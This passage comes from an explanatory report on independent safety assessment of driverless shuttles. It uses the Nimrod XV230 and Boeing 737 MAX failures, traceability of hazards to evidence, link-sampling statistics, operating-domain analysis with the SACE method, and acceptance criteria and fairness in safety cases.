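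Explaining a problem is sometimes hard to separate from giving advice. If the developer is choosing between two sensors and the assessor explains the drawbacks of only one, that will sound like a recommendation to buy the other. The assessor can reduce this risk by describing the consequences of both choices, leaving the developer to record its own reasons for choosing, and keeping a written note of the conversation. If an assessor has already given advice, someone else on the team should judge that part of the argument.

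### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described this as Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident in theatre since the Falklands War. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. It traced the danger to design flaws in the original fitting of the duct in about 1969, the addition of a supplementary air-conditioning system in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling modification in about 1989.

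BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

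QinetiQ should have checked whether BAE Systems had assessed the risks appropriately and included evidence that the safeguards worked, and should have advised the ministry on what it found. But nobody had properly defined QinetiQ's role, and QinetiQ never clarified it. The project team also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then rated the fire hazard as "tolerable".

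The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists errors in the safety case that an attentive reader would have questioned. One was a claim that a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out, which had no such system. The safety case also stated that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, when crews routinely used it throughout the flight. Visiting the aircraft and talking to a crew would have exposed both errors.

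A third error was the safety case's estimate of one fuel-coupling leak per million flying hours. By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 26 leaks a year would imply 26 million flying hours a year, or about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night. An assessor could have rejected the figure in a few minutes by checking it against the maintenance records.

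On paper, QinetiQ was quite independent, because it was a separate company from BAE Systems and had not designed the aircraft. Its commercial position was more complicated, because the ministry was privatising it at the time. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) dates the start of the competition for a private investor to March 2002. Haddon-Cave's summary criticises QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant", but does not blame the sale. According to the summary, everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case was therefore a paperwork exercise. QinetiQ shared this assumption even though it was a separate company.

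The Nimrod case shows that organisational separation is of little use if the assessor does not do the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, but that conclusion covers BAE Systems and the ministry as well as QinetiQ, so the case does not show that a diligent adviser would have saved the aircraft. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ promised to learn from the report.

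The Nimrod case shows the minimum that an assessor must do, but autonomous systems require much more. The Nimrod had a human crew and a design that engineers could inspect, and anyone who compared the safety case with the aircraft could see its flaws. Assessors of a learned pedestrian detector could read every document and ride every route and still miss a type of pedestrian that it fails to recognise.

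In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority for military aircraft. The ISA Working Group revised its Code after checking it against the inquiry's report.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software known as MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. MCAS relied on only one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

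The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the aircraft in 2017. The law allows the FAA to delegate parts of its certification work because its staff is limited, and a reorganisation in 2005 gave manufacturers more authority over that work. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives checked on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its requirements, while Boeing paid their salaries.

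The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls this arrangement "conflicted representation". The committee's staff found that in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of faulty sensor data on it, both of which turned out to be central to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly. The representative did not tell the FAA and was not required to.

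Another document suggests that representatives sometimes adopted the company's interests as their own. In 2013, one agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training. The problem extended beyond the MAX. When Boeing and the FAA settled several enforcement cases over other matters in 2015, the FAA stipulated that the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation programme "will not advocate" for the company.

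In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The survey took place almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight cannot have inflated the figure. But the figure does not show how often the pressure changed a decision, or how many of those decisions concerned the MAX.

The regulator had also come under pressure. The committee's staff describe cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service thought there was too much external influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Being a separate organisation with legal powers over Boeing evidently did not guarantee the FAA's independence.

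The committee's report warrants some caution because Democratic staff wrote it and examined only Boeing's delegation programme. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the staff took as proof that the regulations were inadequate. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) quotes Boeing as saying that it had "learned many hard lessons". The authorised representatives were also not independent safety assessors in the full sense, since their task was to check compliance with FAA requirements, not to judge the whole argument for the aircraft's safety.

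With those limits, the case shows that a competent insider can find a serious flaw and still fail to get it fixed, but not that an outsider would have found it. Boeing also withheld a simulator test from the FAA. In that test, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but Boeing had no obligation to disclose the result. An outside assessor who could see only what the FAA saw might well have approved the aircraft too.

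MCAS acted without a pilot's command, but the MAX was not an autonomous aircraft, and Boeing's safety argument relied on the pilots to correct a malfunction. *ISA WG Webinar 1* (2020), the ISA Working Group's answers to questions from an online seminar, offers the personal opinion that ordinary safety analysis could have identified the danger of relying on them. The shuttles have no pilot on board, and the remote assistants cannot brake, so their assessor has to find the equivalent weakness in how the software responds, where the established methods of analysis are less reliable.

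### Whether outsiders know enough

One participant in that seminar, who had worked on the same system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were somewhere in the supply chain, and asked how an assessor could use their knowledge without acquiring their conflicts of interest. The ISA Working Group replied that contracts with suppliers can provide for technical support and protect independence, but that there are "no 'free lunches'".

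This is a serious objection to outside assessment, particularly for autonomous systems. Many of the people who understand a shuttle's pedestrian detector work for its developer, and many of the others work for the developer's competitors. Froome thinks that a company may reasonably refuse an assessor from a competitor, because a non-disclosure agreement cannot make the assessor forget what they have learned, but accepts that this may make it harder to find someone with experience of the field.

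The Nimrod inquiry also supports the objection. The Military Aviation Authority repeats Haddon-Cave's complaint that defence project teams routinely outsourced safety cases to consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft, some of whom might never have seen one. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to bring the work back in-house. His complaint was about the people who write safety cases, but it applies equally to an assessor who has never seen the system.

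An assessor does not need to know as much as the developer, because the developer's engineers can supply the knowledge while someone else makes the judgement. An engineer who has worked on a detector for five years is well placed to explain when it fails, but probably should not be the one to decide whether it fails too often. The assessor has to know enough to recognise a poor explanation and ask for the recordings behind it, which is a skill in its own right. In an article summarised in the Military Aviation Authority's manual, the safety researcher Tim Kelly warns that organisations recognise the need for people who can write a safety case but often overlook the need for people who can criticise one.

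UL 4600 also divides the work. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the development team uses its expertise to assess the technical substance of its own work, and the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. This makes good use of scarce expertise, but it leaves the deepest technical examination to the people with the greatest stake in the result. For the pedestrian detector, at least, the independent assessor should also test some of the technical conclusions.

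Whether an internal or an external assessor is better depends on the company. Internal assessors hear about problems early, know whom to ask and can attend meetings for years. A large manufacturer could let them report directly to the board, pay them a salary with no bonus or shares tied to a launch, and protect them from dismissal. The health and safety department that inspired the British role worked inside a power company and reported to its board. A start-up with 60 employees and one product cannot offer the same protection, because everybody's job depends on the launch.

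External assessors usually have other clients and can afford to lose one. But they see less of the project, and hiring them doesn't guarantee quality. They can be negligent, as the Nimrod case shows, and the ISA Working Group notes that nobody in Britain regulates assessors as a profession, although some industries, such as rail and air, have their own registration or competence schemes.

For the shuttles, an external lead assessor looks like the better choice, provided that the operator pays the fee whatever the finding and the team includes someone who understands machine learning and has no stake in the developer. The developer's safety engineers should still do their reviews and give the assessor all the results, including concerns their managers rejected. The contract should also allow any of the developer's engineers to speak to the assessor without a manager present, and require the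 safety engineers to report serious concerns to the assessor. If reporting were optional, the decision would be left to someone who depends on the developer for their job.

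## Tracing claims to hazards, requirements and evidence

An assessor with access to all the shuttle developer's records still has to find the relevant ones. The safety case might refer to several hundred test reports, design documents and meeting minutes, and only a handful of them bear on any one hazard. The assessor therefore relies on traceability, the ability to follow every claim to its hazard, requirement and evidence, and back again. Under guidance from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, an assessor reviewing a change to a service records early on where the safety case deals with each key topic, before judging the case.

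### One hazard from end to end

The shuttles pass parked vans all day, and a child could step out from behind one. This hazard belongs in the operator's hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what anyone has done about it. UL makes a hazard log compulsory in its autonomous vehicle standard, UL 4600, but accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards. The entry in the log starts a chain:

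| Step | What the shuttle documents contain |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A child steps out from behind a parked van into the path of a shuttle. |
| Safety requirement | A shuttle must not exceed 15 km/h while passing a parked vehicle tall enough to hide a child. |
| Design feature | The driving software measures the height of vehicles parked beside the lane and slows the shuttle before it reaches a tall one. |
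| Test | In 50 runs on a track, a child-sized dummy moved out from behind a van, and the shuttle stopped in time in all of them. |
| Claim | The shuttles stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. |

The 15 km/h limit comes from a survey of sight lines. The developer found that a child stepping out from the far end of a parked van comes into view at least 6 metres ahead of the shuttle. With a reaction time of half a second, a shuttle at 15 km/h stops in just under 4 metres on a dry road and about 5 metres on wet cobbles. At 30 km/h it needs about 11 metres even on a dry road.

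The assessor follows the chain in both directions. Going forward from a hazard, the assessor asks at each step what the developer did about it, which reveals anything missing. Going backward from a claim or a test report, the assessor asks why it is there, which reveals unsupported claims and tests that the argument doesn't use. A forward trace would never reach those tests, because no link leads to them.

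The assessor has to open the documents when tracing in either direction. Engineers often keep trace links in a database, where they can create one in a few seconds even if the linked report has nothing to do with the requirement.

Suppose the assessor reads in the van test report that the developer tested software release 4.1, but the fleet now runs release 4.3. According to the release notes, the developer narrowed the rule in release 4.2 because passengers had complained about constant slowing on streets full of parked vans. The shuttles now slow down only for tall vehicles within a metre of the lane. On one street the parking bays are 1.2 metres from the lane, so shuttles pass the vans there at 30 km/h. A child on that street comes into view about 7 metres ahead of a shuttle that needs 11 metres to stop.

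All five entries in the table still exist and every link between them works, so an assessor who checked only that the links were present would have found nothing wrong. If the service is already running, the assessor should report this finding by phone the same day.

### Other breaks in the chain

A hazard may have no matching requirement. This easily happens when one group lists the hazards and another writes the requirements, or when everyone thinks a danger is someone else's responsibility. The shuttle's hazard log might include a passenger's coat caught in a closing door, which the developer and the door supplier each left to the other. An assessor could not have traced the Nimrod's fire hazard far forward, because BAE Systems had left it open.

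If a test supports no claim, the assessor should ask what it was for. Often the answer is harmless, because engineers run plenty of tests out of curiosity. But the developer may have claimed that the shuttles could detect a crouching child, run a test that went badly, and then deleted the claim. The test report might then be the only remaining sign of the problem.

An assumption may have no owner, meaning no named person who checks that it still holds and warns the operator if it doesn't. The 6-metre sight line assumes that vans park inside the marked bays. If a delivery driver stops outside a bay and the sight line shrinks to 4 metres, a shuttle at 15 km/h can only just stop in time on a dry road, and on wet cobbles it will hit the child. The council paints the bays and traffic wardens enforce them, but perhaps nobody has told either that the shuttles' safety depends on their work. Assumptions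 tend to sit in footnotes to calculations, and they probably get overlooked more easily than requirements or tests because no engineer has to deliver them.

Evidence from old software, as in the van test, is likely to be the most common break in the trace from claim to evidence on a driverless fleet, because developers release software so often. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety. They propose "live" safety cases, whose links always lead to the latest version of each test result or design document. When something changes, a program identifies which parts of the argument the change affects.

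On the shuttles, such a program could have flagged the van test as soon as the developer narrowed the slowing rule, if somebody had recorded that the test depended on the rule. But live links that always lead to the newest report allow the evidence behind a claim to change after the assessor has reviewed it. The assessor therefore needs a frozen copy of the safety case, labelled with its release number, and the formal opinion should refer to that copy.

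### Scoring the support for each claim

A claim can be linked to the right document for the right release and still get very little support from it. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, proposes a way to grade that support. The method starts with individual claims and pieces of evidence, then moves to the claims in aggregate.

Assessors examine each claim for procedural support (the company has formally specified a process) and implementation support (it can demonstrate that people applied the process). For the claim about the hidden child, procedural support would include a written rule that engineers must repeat the van test on every release, with the number of runs and the definition of a pass. Implementation support would include the records of those runs. The shuttle developer might have an excellent rule but no records for releases 4.2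 and 4.3. Another developer might have no written rule but have run all the right tests because one conscientious engineer remembered to, and those tests could lapse when that engineer left. A single mark for "support" would not distinguish these companies, which need different remedies.

Schnelle and colleagues assess the status of the evidence separately from the support for the claim. For the shuttles, an assessor might ask whether the van test report is final or a draft, and which release it covers. The separation is useful because one report often supports several claims. If the van test is out of date, the assessor needs to find every claim that relies on it, including any about cyclists or wheelchair users.

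Schnelle and colleagues provide detailed tables for scoring claim support and evidence status. Scores make it easier for two reviewers to compare their judgements and for a company to see whether a safety case is improving. They are less helpful when added up, because a high score for the folding seats does nothing to protect a child in the road. An assessor should therefore be wary of any average and look first at the lowest scores among the claims about protecting people from serious injury.

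The method is also quite close to an audit. Asking whether a process exists and whether people applied it won't reveal that the process was poor. Froome insisted on assessment for this reason. A developer could specify a van test with an unrealistic dummy, run it faithfully on every release and earn good marks for both kinds of support. Schnelle and colleagues seem aware of this. They call the method "not conclusive on its own" and a starting point for a broader assessment of credibility, and they intend the results mainly for decisions inside the company.

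In October 2025, four months after the Waymo paper, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2025), issued a 21-page best practice on the same question of how well evidence supports the claims in a safety case. Its principles, assessment criteria and examples are meant to help reviewers find gaps and evaluate uncertainties. The consortium is an industry programme linked to SAE, the engineering society. Its member companies wrote the document together, including Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Aurora's safety chief, Beuse (2025), explains in *Guiding the Industry* that the best practice concentrates on the lowest-level claims, which are detailed, testable and rest directly on evidence, and that it works with any notation for safety cases.

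Beuse calls the guidance the first of its kind, which slightly overstates its novelty given the Waymo paper. More importantly, the Waymo paper gives one company's view, whereas SAE Update (2024) reports that AVSC members must all agree before they publish a best practice. Unanimity gives the document more weight across the industry, but it also lets any member block a criterion it would fail. An assessor should probably treat the new practice as a minimum, especially as Beuse says that Aurora already exceeds it.

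The outside testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety methods in 2025, and Waymo (2025) quotes a TÜV SÜD director on the value of the same two ideas, "procedural rigor and implementation evidence".

### Who checks what under UL 4600

Under UL 4600, the independent assessor mainly checks completeness and traceability and leaves the technical substance to the developer's own experts. To conform, a developer needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. The names of these two roles have caused some confusion. The first edition called the developer's part a "self-audit", and the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), changed this to "self-assessment". The new name describes the developer's work better, but the independent "assessor" still does something closer to an audit.

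The assessor can check completeness against a very long list of prompts. The original standard ran to 281 pages, mostly listing things a developer might forget. Mobility Engineering mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. UL grades these prompts from "recommended" to "mandatory", and developers can skip the ones that don't matter for their vehicle. The shuttle assessor would check that the safety case either covers each prompt or gives a good reason for leaving it out.

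There is a sensible case for this division of labour, because developers of new kinds of vehicle are at least as likely to overlook a hazard as to miscalculate one. An outsider with a good list of hazards can spot an omission without years of experience with pedestrian detectors. An audit of the trace links would also have caught the outdated van test if the auditor had read the report.

But nobody outside the development team, including the independent assessor, would have to check whether the sight-line survey was accurate, whether the dummy moves like a real child, whether the detector can recognise a child in a dark coat, or whether 50 runs are enough. If the developer's experts are wrong about any of these, the chain will look the same. And since UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be one of the developer's employees, the developer can conform without any outsider examining anything.

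The public could not fill the gap. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer does not have to show the technical content of its safety case to anyone outside the company. The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A town council that asked for proof of conformance could receive a favourable report and still not know that the shuttles' safety depends on where delivery drivers park.

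Some developers ask for more than the standard's minimum. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, says it has a third party evaluate the argument and review the quality and adequacy of the evidence for each claim. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method in which the reviewer traces a developer's argument to safety cases that experts have already reviewed, and then evaluates the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied the method to safety cases from several developers.

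Comparing a safety case with an existing one is a quick way to notice a missing branch. It works less well for dangers that the existing case didn't consider, and a reference case written for robotaxis or trucks may be of little help with passengers who stand up while the vehicle is moving. Wagner also co-wrote the reference case that the paper names as an example. The same few people appear repeatedly in this field. Beuse, for instance, was on the panel that approved UL 4600 while at Uber, and Aurora also had a seat. Because of this overlap, an assessor should be willing to ask questions that the standards leave out. The overlap doesn't make the standards bad, and the panel also included a consumer safety group and the US transport department.

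### How many links to check

A safety case for a driverless fleet can contain more links than an assessor has time to check. When the consultancy Edge Case (2026) reviewed Aurora's safety case over three months, it examined the structure of the whole argument but only a sample of the claims. Edge Case chose the sample itself, because a developer would be tempted to offer its best work. The announcement of the review does not give the sample's size, so a reader can't tell how far to trust the result.

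Suppose the shuttle safety case has 600 trace links. The assessor picks 59 at random, opens the documents at both ends of each, and finds no broken links. If 5% of the links (30) were broken, the chance of picking 59 sound ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the links are broken, though that still allows for nearly 30 broken links.

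(The assessor never picks the same link twice, so the exact chance is slightly lower, about 0.04. The simpler sum is close enough for planning.)

Checking more links tightens the limit on how many could be broken, but slowly. To be 95% confident that fewer than six links (1%) are broken, the assessor must check 235 links, about four times the original 59, and find none broken. If one of the original 59 turns out to be broken, the assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45 links are broken in total. It is then better to find out why that link broke than to keep sampling. If the cause was a release that went out without new tests, every link to a test from before that release is suspect.

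Random sampling is the wrong method for the worst hazards, because a random sample of 59 links out of 600 will miss any particular link about 90% of the time. If the outdated van test were the only broken link in the safety case, the assessor would most likely find no faults in the sample, and the shuttles would go on passing parked vans at 30 km/h. A child could die as a result, even though the other 599 links were in order.

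The assessor should therefore check every link for every hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone, and sample from the rest. If 40 of the 600 links concern such hazards, checking all 40 takes less time than checking the random sample of 59. The assessor should identify these hazards as when setting the rigour, by asking what would happen if the safeguards failed, and not rely on the developer's risk figures.

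A random sample of links also can't reveal a missing one, because it includes only links that somebody made. The hazard of a coat in the shuttle door has no requirement to link to, so the assessor could check all 600 links without finding the problem. To find it, the assessor has to trace forward from the hazard log.

### A complete chain can still be wrong

Suppose the shuttle developer restores the old slowing rule, repeats the van test on the current release and gets the council to take responsibility for parking in the bays. Even if the assessor then finds every link in order, the shuttles may still hit a child, because the test dummy always stood upright and moved at walking pace. A real child might ride out fast on a scooter or bend down to pick up a ball.

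Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises provide enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The argument about the hidden child has a premise that the dummy behaves enough like real children. If that is false, the argument is unsound even if the documents are linked correctly. The assessor can use traceability to find the premise, but to check whether it is true, someone has to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would make the claim false or leave it unsupported, and then observe how children behave near parked vans.

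A danger that nobody has imagined is even harder to find, because it leaves no trace in the documents. If nobody on the shuttle project has thought of a toddler sitting on the road in front of a shuttle waiting at a stop, too close for the sensors to see, the safety case will contain no hazard, requirement or test for it, and the assessor will find no broken link. UL 4600 describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to its lists.

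## Checking that the argument fits the place and time of use

Besides tracing the argument, the assessor looks for contextual justification, the reasons a claim and its evidence hold for this system, in this place, for this use. Most evidence in a safety case needs such justification because it was gathered under different conditions, such as on a test track, in a simulator or with an earlier software release.

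The safety argument may also come from another town. Suppose the operator has run its shuttles in town A and now wants to use the same safety case in town B. The table counts dangerous events, in which a shuttle brakes too late for somebody in the road, whether or not it hits them. Crowds are harder for the shuttles than ordinary crossings because people in a crowd hide one another.

| Each month | Town A | Town B |
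|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous events at crossings (one per million) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crowds | 100 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous events in crowds (one per 10,000) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| All dangerous events | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The vehicle is the same in both towns, but the risk is about ten times higher in town B. Town A can expect a dangerous event about once every four years, and town B about once every five months.

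Town A has a 79% chance of going a whole year without a dangerous event, so a clean first year there is likely and would not have warned anyone. Town A's average rate doesn't apply to town B either. Its shuttles have about two dangerous events per million encounters, counting crossings and crowds together. If the operator applies that rate to town B's 12,000 encounters a month, it will predict 0.024 events a month, when the expected number is nearly nine times that. The assessor needs separate rates for crossings and crowds, and the number of encounters of each kind in town B.

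The separate rate for crowds is also open to doubt. At 100 crowds a month, the shuttles in town A would take more than eight years to meet 10,000, so the operator can't have measured a rate of one per 10,000 on the street. The rate must have come from tests or simulation, which also need checking. It may also be wrong for town B if the crowds there are football supporters leaving a stadium and those in town A are cinema queues.

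### The operating domain and its assumptions

The assessor asks where, when, in what weather and around whom the shuttles will run, and how a shuttle can detect that it is about to leave those conditions. The time of day is easy to neglect. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and the child ran out from behind one of several double-parked vehicles. Waymo reported minor injuries. An hour later, the same street would probably have had clear sight lines and no children.

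The assessor checks that each assumption has an owner, and also asks what evidence shows it holds in this town and what happens to the argument if it is false. The best evidence comes from observation. If the operator says delivery vans leave the shopping street by ten o'clock because the town's rules require it, the assessor should visit at eleven to see whether any are still there.

A University of York method makes this work more systematic. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages that run alongside a project's ordinary safety engineering, each producing part of the safety case. It is for assessors as well as developers.

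In the first stage, the developer defines the operating context. The developer states what the system does by itself and what it leaves to people, such as advising a stopped shuttle. The developer then describes the operating domain in a model that lists everything in the surroundings that could affect safety, and writes operating scenarios, which are sequences of events such as "a shuttle and a pedestrian approach the same crossing". The developer must check the model and the scenarios and record the results, which the assessor can use as evidence.

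A model of the operating environment can have too little detail or too much. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. A model that lists only "people" will miss differences between children and adults that matter for safety, so it should list them separately. But more detail quickly makes the analysis unmanageable, since ten features with four possible values each already give more than a million combinations.

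Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a town street. They want developers to leave as few scenarios unlisted as possible, and suggest comparing the list with records of what systems have met in operation. The assessor of the shuttles could do this on a small scale by riding the routes for a week and checking each encounter against the list. If 6 out of 300 encounters fit none of the listed scenarios, the list misses roughly 2% of what happens on the routes in an ordinary week, and presumably more on unusual days.

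### From the operating context to requirements

SACE's second stage looks for scenarios that could end badly. The developer breaks each scenario into steps, finds the points at which the system has to decide something, and compares what is really there with what the system believes is there. For a shuttle approaching a crossing, part of the result might look like this:

| Is someone in the road? | Does the shuttle think so? | What the shuttle does | Outcome |
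|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slows but does not stop | Collision, probably less severe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Safe |
| Yes | No | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brakes hard | A standing passenger may fall |

Assessors are most likely to neglect the case in the first row. The shuttle detects the pedestrian correctly but still makes the wrong decision, so an assessor who concentrated on the pedestrian detector would miss the problem.

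In the third stage, the developer writes a safe operating concept, which contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", requirements for how the whole system must behave and, where necessary, a reduced operating domain (tighter limits under certain conditions). A requirement for town B might be: "While a crowd is beside the lane, the shuttle shall not exceed 10 km/h." At that speed a shuttle stops in less than 3 metres even on wet cobbles. A reduced domain might keep the shuttles out of the market street on market days. If 1,900 of town B's 2,000 monthly crowds gather there on those days, the restriction brings the rate back down to 0.02 dangerous events a month.

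The fourth stage turns each requirement into requirements for the parts of the system. A shuttle needs just under 20 metres to slow from 30 to 10 km/h, allowing half a second to react and braking at 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. The detector must therefore recognise a crowd from at least 20 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues warn that recording a link between two such requirements is not enough, because someone has to explain why meeting the lower one is sufficient to meet the higher one. Here the explanation is a calculation that the assessor can check on the street. If a bend in town B hides the market until a shuttle is 12 metres away, even a perfect detector can't meet the requirement.

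A later stage covers what happens when the system ends up outside its operating domain anyway. If sudden hail blinds the sensors, the shuttle has to detect this and reach a state of minimum risk. The assessor would ask whether stopping on the spot is acceptable everywhere on the route, including on a level crossing.

SACE has limits that matter for the shuttles. It covers work done before a system enters service, but not later safety management. It also deals with a single autonomous system, so a developer who followed it faithfully could miss the problem of three shuttles calling two assistants at once. Finally, it assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined.

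### Deciding what is safe enough

An acceptance criterion states how much risk a project will accept. The same figures can pass one criterion and fail another. Suppose that human-driven buses in town B would cause 0.3 dangerous events a month, against 0.21 for the shuttles:

- Under a fixed limit of one dangerous event a year, town A passes and town B fails, with about 2.5.
- Under a comparison with the buses, town B passes.
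- Under the British principle that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, beating the buses does not settle the matter. The operator must also keep the shuttles out of the market street on market days unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The duty holder and whatever public authority has to accept the risk should choose the criterion, not the assessor. But the assessor can ask who chose it and when, because a developer that sets its criterion after seeing its results will tend to choose one that it meets. The assessor can also ask whether the evidence can show that the system meets the criterion. A limit of one event in 50 years is of little use if the data can't distinguish that rate from one event in five years.

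People disagree about which human drivers an autonomous road vehicle should be compared with. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered the public three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. People may also tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job, in which case matching the human record would not satisfy them.

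Some people propose judging an autonomous car scenario by scenario instead of by its overall average. Hawkins and colleagues say the appeal of this is that it spreads risk more fairly. It is also the better test for the shuttles, since an operator could meet a national average while almost all the danger fell on people at one town's market. But each scenario's standard needs its own evidence, which is scarcest for the rarest scenarios.

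### Who bears the risk

Several of the York researchers who developed SACE have made it part of a broader structure called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ethical argument about the use of an AI system, supports it with a SACE argument about the safety of the whole system, and supports that in turn with arguments about the AI models inside.

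A "balanced" safety case addresses safety alongside other values, such as privacy and fairness, and justifies any trade-offs. For example, the shuttle operator could count crowds most accurately by keeping all its video, but it would then be storing footage of thousands of people without their consent.

"Integrated" means that the ethical, social and technical parts have to connect. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with software that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden large change in the dose of one drug can harm the patient. The software recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The developers traced this clinical hazard to the software's training, penalised large dose changes during training and altered the inputs, which cut the figure to 8%. They would have had no reason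 to do this if they had looked only at the software's average performance.

"Grounded" means that the argument follows established safety practice, including the principle that safety depends on context. Habli and colleagues draw on studies of how people actually work, which often differs from the official procedure. In intensive care, the procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency the nurse may have to act on a doctor's spoken instruction. If designers automate only the official procedure, they can remove an adjustment that was keeping patients safe.

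The BIG argument goes furthest beyond technical safety in its treatment of justice. It requires a claim that the distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy is "equitable across all affected stakeholders". The developer has to show that no group bears risk without benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

Closing the market street to the shuttles on market days would remove about 90% of town B's risk, but people who can't walk far would lose their transport on the day they most want it. Sending the shuttles down a neighbouring street would keep the service running but move the risk to residents there, who might not have a stop. If that street has a nursery, the new risk would fall on children. A single figure for dangerous events would not show who loses transport or who takes on the risk, and both matter when deciding where the shuttles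 run.

An engineer hired to assess a braking system has no special authority to say what is fair. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, and they call for case studies on real systems. It seems reasonable to ask the assessor only to check that the operator has identified the groups affected and estimated the risk to each, and that somebody accountable to those groups, probably the council in town B's case, has accepted the result.

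### What a change does to the finding

Even in the town that was assessed, a finding applies to one software version and one way of operating. The shuttles might later receive a new software release or a different laser scanner, run longer hours, or have one remote assistant instead of two. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical for software that changes every few weeks, so the operator uses a change-impact analysis to identify which parts of the safety argument a change could affect.

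The analysis starts with a precise description of the change. The operator then follows the trace links from the changed part to every claim that relies on it. The operator also looks for other parts of the system that use the changed part's output, because they may behave differently even though nobody has modified them. Finally, the operator sorts the evidence into what still holds, what engineers must repeat and what is missing.

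Suppose a new release gets better at predicting whether a person at the kerb is about to cross. The claim about stopping at crossings depends on these predictions, but the rule for pulling away from a stop may use them too. At a stop, the people at the kerb are passengers who have just got off, and some will walk round the front of the shuttle. The operator should repeat the tests for both crossings and stops.

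The assessor should spend the most time on the parts that the operator has marked "not affected", since nobody will test them again. Ten releases may also each have a negligible effect on stopping distance but a significant effect together, so the assessor might ask for a complete set of tests at fixed intervals, however minor the changes in between.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

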